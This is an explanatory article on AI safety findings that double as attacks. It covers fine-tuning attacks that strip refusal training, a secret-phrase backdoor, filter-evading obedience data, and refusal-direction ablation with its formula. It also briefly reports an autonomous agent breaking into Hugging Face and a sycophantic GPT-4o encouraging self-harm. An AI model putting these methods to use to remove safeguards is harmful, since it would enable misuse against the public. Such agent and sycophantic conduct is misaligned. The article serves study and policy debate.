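# Alignment and interpretability findings that double as attack recipes

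## How a safety result can also serve an attacker

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. One branch, alignment, works on getting a system to behave as people intend, including when someone pushes it to do otherwise. Another branch, interpretability, works on explaining what happens inside the system. Researchers in both fields publish dual-use findings, which are results that help people who want to strengthen a safeguard and also people who want to defeat it.

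*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability, calls the field's techniques "inherently dual-use". One of its examples concerns refusal, when a model declines a request. If researchers publish an account of the internal mechanism that produces refusals, developers can use it to inspect and repair that mechanism, but an attacker with a copy of the model can use it to look for requests that don't trigger a refusal. The same results can help both because of how developers build chat models and who can access the models' internals afterwards.

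### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a neural network, a very large collection of numbers in layers that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. During pretraining, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers when its predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but is not yet an assistant. When given a question, it may answer or it may produce five more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text.

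Post-training comes next and needs less computing power. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also have it produce its own answers and reward the ones people prefer, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Developers can also work on safety before post-training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025. The company filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology-related datasets to about half before it trained the models to refuse.

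Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and removing knowledge afterwards is hard, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. So safety training, which comes later, mostly changes what a model does with what it knows. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still retain what it learned about them in pretraining. An attacker who wants that knowledge only has to get past the refusal, and an input that does this is called a jailbreak.

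### Weights, activations, and who can touch them

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's weights. A modern model has billions of them, and after training they stay fixed, the same for every user. Activations are different numbers: the ones the model computes while it processes a particular piece of text. At each layer, for each word or word fragment, the network produces a long list of numbers, a vector, that carries the result of the computation so far. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the weights as implementing an algorithm, which transforms the activations step by step until an output emerges. In the transformer, the design behind most current chat models, each layer does roughly this:

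h_new = h + f(h, W)

Here h is the activation vector arriving at the layer, W is the layer's weights, and f is the computation the layer performs. Changing the prompt changes h but not W, so an edit to W changes the model for every prompt.

A chat user controls only the input text, but someone who has the model's weights can also read its activations h, change them partway through the computation, or edit the weights W and save the result. Attacks that use this access are called white-box attacks. They matter a lot for refusal because, in many models, a single direction in activation space controls much of the refusal behavior.

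Who can access a model's internals depends on how the developer releases it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a range of release options, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download. For an attacker, the big difference is between a hosted model and an open-weight model.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, and monitor for misuse. When Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The provider can also withdraw a model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and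 prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company reverted to the old one.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. The developer can't enforce any of the controls above on a downloaded copy, so whoever has it can leave out the filters, retrain the model and share the result. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models. It had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote, and OpenAI had no way to recall it. Hosting sites can take copies down, but the *International AI Safety Report* considers this a real barrier only to casual misusers and a weak one to determined ones, since copies remain on private disks and other sites.

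The distinction between open-weight and closed models is not sharp. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune the model, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have removed safeguards through such a service as well as from downloaded weights, though a provider can inspect the training data and close the account. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights and modify them as they would an open model's, although according to the *International AI Safety Report* there were no known, publicly confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025. An attacker can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that carry over to similar closed ones.

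Open weights also help defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public download, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its production systems. Its responders first turned to hosted frontier models for help with the analysis. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the services refused because the material contained real attack commands and exploit code, which their safeguards treated as offensive. The team finished the work on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Such safeguards respond to what a request looks like, and an investigator's request can contain the same material as an attacker's. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued more generally that open weights help defenders in a July letter asking policymakers not to prohibit them. Some of the signatories release such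 models themselves and so have a stake in the outcome, but the Hugging Face case does not depend on the letter.

### Why safety researchers publish failures

Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability researchers hope to monitor a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, predict how it will act in new situations, and modify its internal mechanisms. A white-box attacker also wants to modify those mechanisms. The same review lists better red-teaming among the field's applications. Red-teaming means trying to draw unsafe output from a model so that its developers learn where it fails.

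Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research must demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. If a system scores 99.9% on a test, the 0.1% of cases that failed are therefore more informative than the score, because an attacker will go straight to those cases.

A safeguard holds only if it works against every possible input and, for an open-weight model, after every possible modification. No finite number of passed tests can establish this, but one counterexample is enough to refute it. That counterexample is itself a working attack, or very nearly one. The most decisive evidence that safety researchers can produce therefore tends to come in a form that an attacker can use, however careful the researchers are.

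Developers can test attacks on their own safeguards without publishing them, and some do, but people have a poor record of evaluating their own safeguards. Casper and colleagues find that defences against retraining look far stronger in the papers that propose them than when a second team attacks them. Checks by a second team are also rare. Navaie reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. One person did the coding and the sample is tiny, so the true share could be well above zero (the confidence interval runs up to 28%). Still, these results give little reason to think the field has more outside scrutiny than it needs.

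### Four things a paper can release

Publishing an attack can mean releasing a finding, a method, code or data, or a modified model. Each saves an attacker a different amount of work.

A finding is the bare result that a particular safeguard fails on particular models at a particular rate. It tells an attacker that an attack is likely to succeed and perhaps where to start, but the attacker still has to do all the work of building it. Researchers can choose to publish only the finding. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can use public posts to influence what AI search engines cite, reports its measurements but withholds its templates for generating content and any other tools that would "directly lower the barrier for misuse". The rationale is that would-be manipulators can already buy the know-how, whereas defenders lack the measurements.

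A method is a description complete enough for a skilled reader to repeat the work. An attacker who has one doesn't need to discover the technique, but still needs the skill to carry it out. That requirement provides quite a lot of protection if the method takes months of engineering, and almost none if it takes half a page of algebra and a few standard software libraries.

When a paper releases its code and data, an attacker needs much less skill, because they can run the code without understanding it. Norms about releasing such material are unsettled, at least in the neighbouring field of AI agents for offensive hacking. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers in that field and found that exactly half released their source code or prompts. Awareness of the risk did not make researchers more likely to withhold material. Of the papers that released it, 70% acknowledged that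 it was dual-use, compared with 44% of those that withheld it.

Anyone who downloads a modified model can use it without knowing how to modify one, and needs only the code that runs any model. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested how consistently models refuse to help with terrorist attacks. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100, and a version with the refusals removed scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The same investigation found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot, but use is much harder to measure than availability.

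A developer can publish a safety finding without releasing the model that produced it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even these versions stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas. OpenAI did not release the modified models, so outsiders had to trust a verdict that the company's own advisory group had reviewed. Navaie compares this kind of disclosure to that of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and adverse-event data but not the synthesis route.

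Publishing a method without code offers only limited protection, because somebody else may build from the paper and release the code or a finished model.

### Misuse, spillover and what counts as a gain

People often worry that safety research speeds up AI progress in general, which is a different harm from helping attackers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and asks researchers to show that their work improves safety without simply making models more capable. Its example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs. Models that are more accurate overall tend to be better at it, but researchers can improve it without raising accuracy much. *Safetywashing* (2024) goes further and criticizes developers and grant applicants who present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The concern had reached interpretability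 by 2023, when *Representation Engineering*, a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations, included a checklist that asks how the work might hasten general capabilities or catastrophic risk. The paper's answer is that people may come to worry less about deceptive models, and that developers or countries may then race harder.

Capability spillover and misuse can occur independently. Spillover does harm when everyone's models improve faster than anyone can make them safe, even if there is no attacker. Misuse can happen without any improvement in models, because a person can take an existing model and remove what kept it from helping with a crime. A technique for removing refusal could therefore score perfectly on a capabilities checklist, since it makes no model smarter, and still give an attacker exactly what they need. The cases that follow concern misuse.

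The useful measure for misuse is marginal risk, the risk that a release or publication adds beyond what was already available. The *International AI Safety Report* applies this idea to open-weight models and warns that small increases, each defensible alone, can add up to a large one. The idea also applies to papers. If attackers could already remove a safeguard easily, a paper describing another way adds little risk, but a paper that reduces a specialist's project to an afternoon's work adds a lot, even if specialists already knew the method.

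The benefit to defenders needs the same careful assessment, because they may know about a flaw without being able to fix it. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to work with developers on a repair before publishing detailed analyses of how deployed models fail. That advice makes sense for a hosted model, since the provider can change the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can repair the next version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. A finding about such a model may still help defenders a great deal if it leads a company to stop relying on a safeguard that does not work or to change what it releases next. An assessment of each case therefore has to cover both what attackers gained that they did not already have and what defenders gained that they could act on.

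## Fine-tuning experiments that removed safety training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular job, such as answering a company's customers in its house style. Meta's guide to Llama 2, the open-weight model family it released in July 2023, suggested fine-tuning, and OpenAI began offering it as a service for GPT-3.5 Turbo that August. Customers upload their examples, OpenAI runs the training on its own machines, and the customers can then use the new model without access to its weights.

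Developers use fine-tuning to add safety behaviour to a model, and a fine-tuning attack uses the same process to remove it. Researchers published five papers on such attacks in October and November 2023. None reported a cost above $245. The models the researchers attacked are now long out of date, but the results still shape the argument about open weights.

### Five attacks in two months

Four of the five papers attacked Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of Meta's Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the model's safety training in three parts. Meta first trained the model to imitate safe answers to hostile prompts. It then trained a separate model to score answers for safety and used those scores as rewards. Finally, it had the chat model answer prompts that began with a reminder to be safe, then trained the model to give the same answers without the reminder. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues,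 2023) reports that Meta hired more than 350 people for the first part alone.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2-Chat model (7 billion weights) on ten examples, each a harmful request paired with an answer that complied. They then posed 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that got the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, after a training run that cost less than $0.20. For the Llama model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with either fifty or a hundred.

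The same result held for other models. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight models from five organisations using a hundred examples and one hour on a GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training. They tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had kept out of the training examples. The original models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and the retrained models to between 98.0% and 99.5%.

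Size gave no protection either. Changing every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware, so Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used low-rank adaptation, a standard way to economise. Where part of the original network computes Wx from its input x, the adapted network computes

h = Wx + BAx

Training leaves the large matrix W fixed and changes only A and B, two thin matrices that contain far fewer numbers. This let the team retrain the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, on one GPU for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the retrained version refused 5 (0.6%). The paper does not give the size of the training set.

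Gade and colleagues, an overlapping team, did the same to the 13-billion-weight version, also for less than $200 and without publishing the size of the training set. Refusals on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, fell from 99% to 2.1%. The team estimates Meta's original training of that model took about $550,000 worth of computing, at least 2,700 times the cost of removing the safety training.

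The fifth paper, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), tested a closed model that was then the most capable available. Zhan, Fang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service as part of a red-teaming project with the company. After training on 340 examples, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. Their cost estimate of under $245 is partly a guess, because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. The answers in the training set came from a weaker open model, a version of Llama 2 70B that already lacked refusals.

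These percentages are not comparable. Qi and colleagues counted only replies with the worst grade. On AdvBench, Gade and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases, which misses replies that politely dodge the question. They also had contractors judge a second set of replies without knowing which model wrote them. The retrained model still followed 99.5% of the instructions in most categories, so the phrase search did not create the result.

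A bigger limitation is that no test established whether anyone could have done harm with the answers. Qi and colleagues call their own assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual". Gade and colleagues complain that 24 of AdvBench's 520 instructions are slight variations on how to build a bomb, while biological weapons rarely appear. The experiments do establish that the models stopped refusing. How much such a model can help a criminal depends on what it learned in training, and in 2023 Lermen's team thought the scope for misuse was still limited.

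### Losing safety by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on three harmless datasets. Alpaca and Dolly are popular collections of everyday instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to answer questions about images. Every run made the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless training data | Replies with the worst grade, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
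| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The safety losses are much smaller than in the deliberate attacks, but they affect people who don't know they have happened. The paper's example is a company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for schoolchildren and assumes that the original safeguards still work. In both models and with every dataset, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. The researchers suspect that the original safety data covered some subjects better than others, but they say pretraining data could be the cause.

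An attacker can deliberately use harmless data to weaken a model's safety training. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that OpenAI's filter blocked an attempt to fine-tune GPT-4 on openly harmful data. Harmless data passed the filter and still raised the model's average harmfulness score on AdvBench from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. Qi and colleagues saw a far smaller change from Alpaca or Dolly, but they used a different model and a different set of requests.

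Filters have trouble catching these attacks because the training examples need not be harmful themselves. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that trained the model to put obedience first but contained no toxic content. None of the filters they tried flagged the examples, and after fine-tuning, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies given the worst grade for harmfulness rose from 0% to 87.3%. Testing the model after fine-tuning can also miss the problem. In another experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a secret phrase. On the ordinary test, 4.2% of the retrained model's replies got the worst grade, compared with 63.3% when the phrase was added.

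### Why a little training undoes a lot

Fine-tuning of the kind used in 2023 looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a request in the training set, aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants, and p is the probability the changed model gives to that answer. The sum shrinks as the wanted answers become more likely. It contains no term for keeping what the model learned earlier, so refusals survive only if they don't conflict with the wanted answers. They do conflict when those answers all comply with harmful requests.

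The model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so a hundred examples only have to change its readiness to answer, and that change carries over to subjects the examples didn't cover. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the models complied with requests on the three subjects held out of training. A Llama 2 model retrained only on English text also gave violating answers to 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. An attack that worked by teaching harmful facts would not have generalised this way.

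The models' other abilities barely changed, which fits the same explanation. Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 0.820 to 0.813. Lermen and colleagues saw a rise from 0.62 to 0.63 on the same exam. Qi and colleagues conclude that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

Accidental loss is harder to explain, since everyday instructions do not require the model to comply with anything harmful. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite some of the model's earlier training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that data rewarding only helpfulness makes the model less harmless. They do not decide between the two explanations, and both could be true.

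### Cheaper attacks on stronger models

The cost of removing safety training kept falling. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing it from Llama 3 70B, a later Meta model, in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and from the 8-billion-weight version for under $0.50. The smaller model could also be retrained on a free cloud service. By the paper's estimate, the work took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The training produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that removes the safeguards from any copy of the model, so one person can share it with any number of people who couldn't have done the training themselves.

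By 2026 attackers also needed much less data. The 2023 papers all relied on supervised fine-tuning, so somebody had to supply the answers. Qi and colleagues used only ten examples, but each needed a harmful answer. GRP-Obliteration, a technique from Microsoft, instead uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that the technique removes a model's safety training with a single unlabelled prompt (one without a written answer) and preserves the model's usefulness.

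For anyone who can rent a GPU, though, the drop in cost from $200 to $2.50 and in examples from ten to one changes little, because removing refusals was already cheap in 2023. The larger change is in how capable the underlying models are. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models with and without their safeguards and finds that, in the Llama 3 family, removing them exposes more dangerous capability in larger models. Russinovich names two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, that now approach the strongest proprietary systems. An attack no better than those of 2023 therefore exposes a far stronger model in 2026.

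### Rival conclusions about open weights

Researchers who demonstrated these attacks disagreed about the policy implications, and some had a policy in mind from the start. *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), an early account of the Llama 2 work, presents the demonstration as "making a case against open-sourcing model weights". Later papers from the same circle are more measured and ask developers to test for fine-tuning attacks before releasing weights, because a release cannot be reversed.

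Yang and colleagues had nearly the same evidence and supported open weights. They want developers to filter harmful text from training data and to look for safeguards that resist retraining. A separate research literature now covers such safeguards, which have performed poorly so far.

Qi and colleagues argue that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risks closer to those of an open one, although the provider keeps more ways to respond. They made this case to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They criticised a legislative framework then before the US Senate, which relied on testing models before deployment and licensing them, because a test of the original model is weak evidence about a version that a customer has since retrained. They also ask who is liable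 when a developer adds safeguards, a customer removes them, perhaps by accident, and the resulting model causes harm. They thought that nobody might be liable under US law at the time.

The attacks show that refusals add almost nothing to the safety of an open-weight model against someone who wants to remove them, so anyone assessing a release should assume the model will refuse nothing. Whether that model is too dangerous to release depends on what it can do and on its marginal risk, the measure that the International AI Safety Report 2026 applies to open weights. The attacks are therefore compatible with releasing a weak model, but developers cannot justify releasing a strong one by pointing to its safety training.

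### OpenAI turns the attack into a test

OpenAI made that assumption when it tested gpt-oss before release, using versions it had deliberately made dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* criticises the usual practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refuses, since this tests only the version the developer releases. The paper cites Yang and colleagues' work among its evidence that attackers may retrain the model.

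In the study, OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. In the first stage, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% while preserving general ability. In the second stage, it tried to make the model better at biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and at hacking, using practice challenges. The 2023 attacks removed safety training but did not try to add skills.

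On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the malicious training it scored above the human experts. Testing only the released version would not have shown what the model knew. On another test, which involved finding errors in laboratory protocols, the model stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that skill.

OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. On the company's four biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and trailed it on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. It also trailed o3 in hacking. OpenAI also checked whether the release would advance what open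 models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored as high as gpt-oss or close to it. These findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so its comparison understated how dangerous they could be and overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. Its worst-case estimate could also be too low, because it covered only what OpenAI's own methods could achieve in August 2025. Attackers can apply better methods to the same weights years later, and the release cannot be undone. OpenAI had halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining as a safeguard, but this seems to have had little effect, since o4-mini, which was pretrained without that cut, did no better on biology tests.

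### What the teams withheld, and whether it helped

Lermen and colleagues kept their model's weights private because somebody might misuse the model. They also withheld the dataset and exact methods because somebody might repeat the work and misuse the resulting model. Gade and colleagues withheld the same things. OpenAI did not release its retrained models and described the training only in outline. It judged that the value of openness outweighed the little help an outline would give attackers.

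Qi and colleagues promised to publish their code but withheld the harmful requests from their main test and the models' replies, some of which seemed to contain real links to malicious websites. They reported separate results on public test requests so that others could check the work. But they did print the ten obedience examples that had got past every filter. Yang and colleagues published the most, including how they built their data. They admitted "a notable risk of potential misuse" and argued that, without open discussion, attackers would exploit the weakness in secret.

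The obvious objection to publishing these 2023 papers is that they taught readers that the attack works, roughly how much data it takes and which standard technique makes it affordable. Qi and colleagues reply that publishing their code makes little difference, because normal fine-tuning already damages safety. Gade and colleagues add that developers were already publishing versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Falcon without guardrails.

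For open-weight models, it is mostly true that these papers told attackers little they didn't already know. The developer's own guide covered fine-tuning, and hobbyists had removed safety training without help from safety researchers. The researchers' version was more effective, though. On AdvBench, the best-known hobbyist version of Llama 2 13B refused 13.3% of requests, against 2.1% for Gade and colleagues' model, and contractors rated the hobbyist model's answers less helpful. A complete recipe would therefore have helped an attacker, which was a reason to withhold it. But Yang and colleagues had described a similar attack in the same month, so there was a limit to how much harm one team could prevent by withholding its method. *Badllama 3* is harder to defend on these grounds. By mid-2024 there was already enough evidence that the attack was cheap, and making it faster mainly helps people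 who want to use it.

The reply is weaker for closed models. Ordinary customers had no reason to look for training data that would get past OpenAI's filter, so the researchers did find something new for attackers. Both groups also told OpenAI, the only party that could act on the findings. Qi and colleagues did so before they published, and after Zhan and colleagues' disclosure the company began to filter some harmful prompts. Zhan and colleagues then repeated their attack, and their training examples still passed the filter.

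## The discovery that one direction controls refusal

The fine-tuning attacks of 2023 showed that safety training is easy to remove, but they did not show what inside a model produces a refusal. A small team of interpretability researchers then found a mechanism so simple that anyone with the weights could disable it. They announced it in an April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and presented the full evidence that June in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024).

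The team had started by looking for a "refusal circuit", the components of the network that work together to produce a refusal. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, so they looked instead at what the activations represented.

### Concepts as directions

An activation usually contains several thousand numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many interpretability researchers think models represent concepts as directions in this space. On this view, the activation for a cheerful text lies further along a "positive sentiment" direction than one for a gloomy text, and moving an activation along that direction makes the model's output more cheerful.

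By 2024 researchers had found such directions for concepts including truth, sentiment, humour and topic. One of the project's supervisors later commented on the post that they had thought it was "standard wisdom" that most concepts correspond to a single direction, and had not expected the paper to be a big deal.

A common way to find a direction is to compare averages. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded the activations, and subtracted one average from the other:

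r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

μ_harmful is the average activation on the harmful instructions, and μ_harmless is the average on the harmless ones. Individual requests differ in subject, length and wording, but averaging should remove most of that variation and leave the differences that consistently separate the two groups. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

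Any two groups of activations have some difference between their averages, so finding r does not by itself show that r controls refusal. The team hypothesized that requests as different as one for a phishing email and one for a bomb tutorial all produce the same internal feature, and that the model refuses when this feature is present. If that is right, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and inserting it should make the model refuse requests it would normally fulfill.

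Others had tried parts of this before. *Representation Engineering* had added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B, which raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Another group had found a refusal direction that changed a model's multiple-choice answers but did not get it to comply in ordinary conversation. The 2024 team removed the direction in a way that did get models to comply in ordinary conversation.

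### Removing the direction and adding it

To erase the feature, the team used directional ablation, which removes from every activation x its component along r̂:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along r̂, and the formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and the average activation is (4, 7) on harmful requests and (1, 3) on harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose a harmful request produces the activation (2, 11). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10. Ablation subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8), and leaves (−4, 3). The component along r̂ is now 0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0. The part of the activation at right angles to r̂ is (−4, 3) both before and after ablation.

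Adding the direction has the opposite effect. If a harmless request produces the activation (−1, 7), adding r turns it into (2, 11), the same activation the harmful request produced, so the imaginary model can no longer distinguish the two requests.

Ablation removes one of two dimensions from an activation in a two-dimensional model, but only one of several thousand in a real model. An attacker can also make the change permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the network adds anything along r̂ to the activations.

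The team first tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The original models refused nearly all of them. After the team ablated the direction, the models refused far less often and produced unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B, for example, originally declined to write a defamatory article about a US president's drug habit but wrote one after ablation.

The team scored every answer twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a separate model that judges whether a text is unsafe. They needed both scores because the presence or absence of a refusal doesn't settle whether an answer is harmful. One ablated model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another opened with a refusal but went on to give a harmful answer. Ablation also can't supply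 knowledge that a model lacks. When asked for a bomb tutorial, an ablated Gemma 7B gave a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid, which is roughly the recipe for a bath bomb.

In the second test, the team added r while the models processed 100 everyday instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". In a similar case in the April post, the model called a list of books on machine learning unethical.

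The yoga answer has two possible explanations. Adding r might directly make the model refuse, with the talk of danger added as a justification, or it might make the model treat yoga as dangerous and refuse for that reason. Arditi and colleagues make no claim either way and use "refusal direction" only as a label for what the direction does. The distinction matters because, according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

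### Thirteen models, with and without a system prompt

The team ran these tests on 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models' developers had used two approaches to safety training. The team found a direction that passed both tests in every model, which is stronger evidence than a dramatic result in a single model.

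To compare ablation with other jailbreaks, the researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of requests the attack gets the model to comply with, with and without that prompt.

| Model | No attack, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
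|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also leave out the system prompt, so the last column describes the risk from open-weight models. By that measure, the attack works on between three-fifths and four-fifths of requests. With the system prompt in place, the attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded more often than every other jailbreak in the comparison except GCG, which searches for a separate adversarial string for each request and succeeded on 34.5% of them. On the 13B and 70B versions, it succeeded more often than only the handwritten jailbreak prompts, while GCG succeeded on 28.0% and 36.0% of requests. On Qwen 7B the two attacks were level, but ablation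 needs only one change to the model for all requests.

The middle column shows that the attack on Llama 2 70B failed on more than 95% of requests with the system prompt, even though the model had lost its refusal direction. Llama 2's prompt contains lengthy instructions not to produce harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The team guessed that this wording explained the difference, and tested the guess by giving Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models. The success rate barely changed (from 79.2% to 75.5% for Qwen 7B).

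They then tried 12 system prompts. The average success rate was 30.0% on Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9. So Llama 2 seems to respond more to system prompts in general. The paper doesn't explore this further, but the result suggests that a model can have some way of refusing that doesn't depend on this direction.

### What the edited models lost

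Very little changed apart from refusals. The largest Llama 3 model, with 70 billion weights, went from 79.9% to 79.8% on the MMLU exam and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across models and tests, the average drop was below 1%, and in most cases the team could not distinguish the change from noise. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

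Scores on TruthfulQA, by contrast, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. The benchmark consists of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. The team points out that many of them concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a model with safety training and one without it might well answer differently. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited model said there was no definitive proof and then offered reasons why a government might hide the truth.

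That explanation is reasonable, but it can't account for the whole drop. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues trained a refusal direction by optimisation instead of computing it from averages. Removing their direction stopped refusals about as well, and the drop in TruthfulQA score was 40% smaller on average. Part of the 2024 drop therefore came from using a slightly imprecise direction, which also represented something other than refusal.

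Arditi and colleagues also consider each of their measures of model quality flawed in some way, and they warn that the result might not hold for larger, proprietary or future models. They describe the paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find the direction.

### What the researchers wrote about the risk

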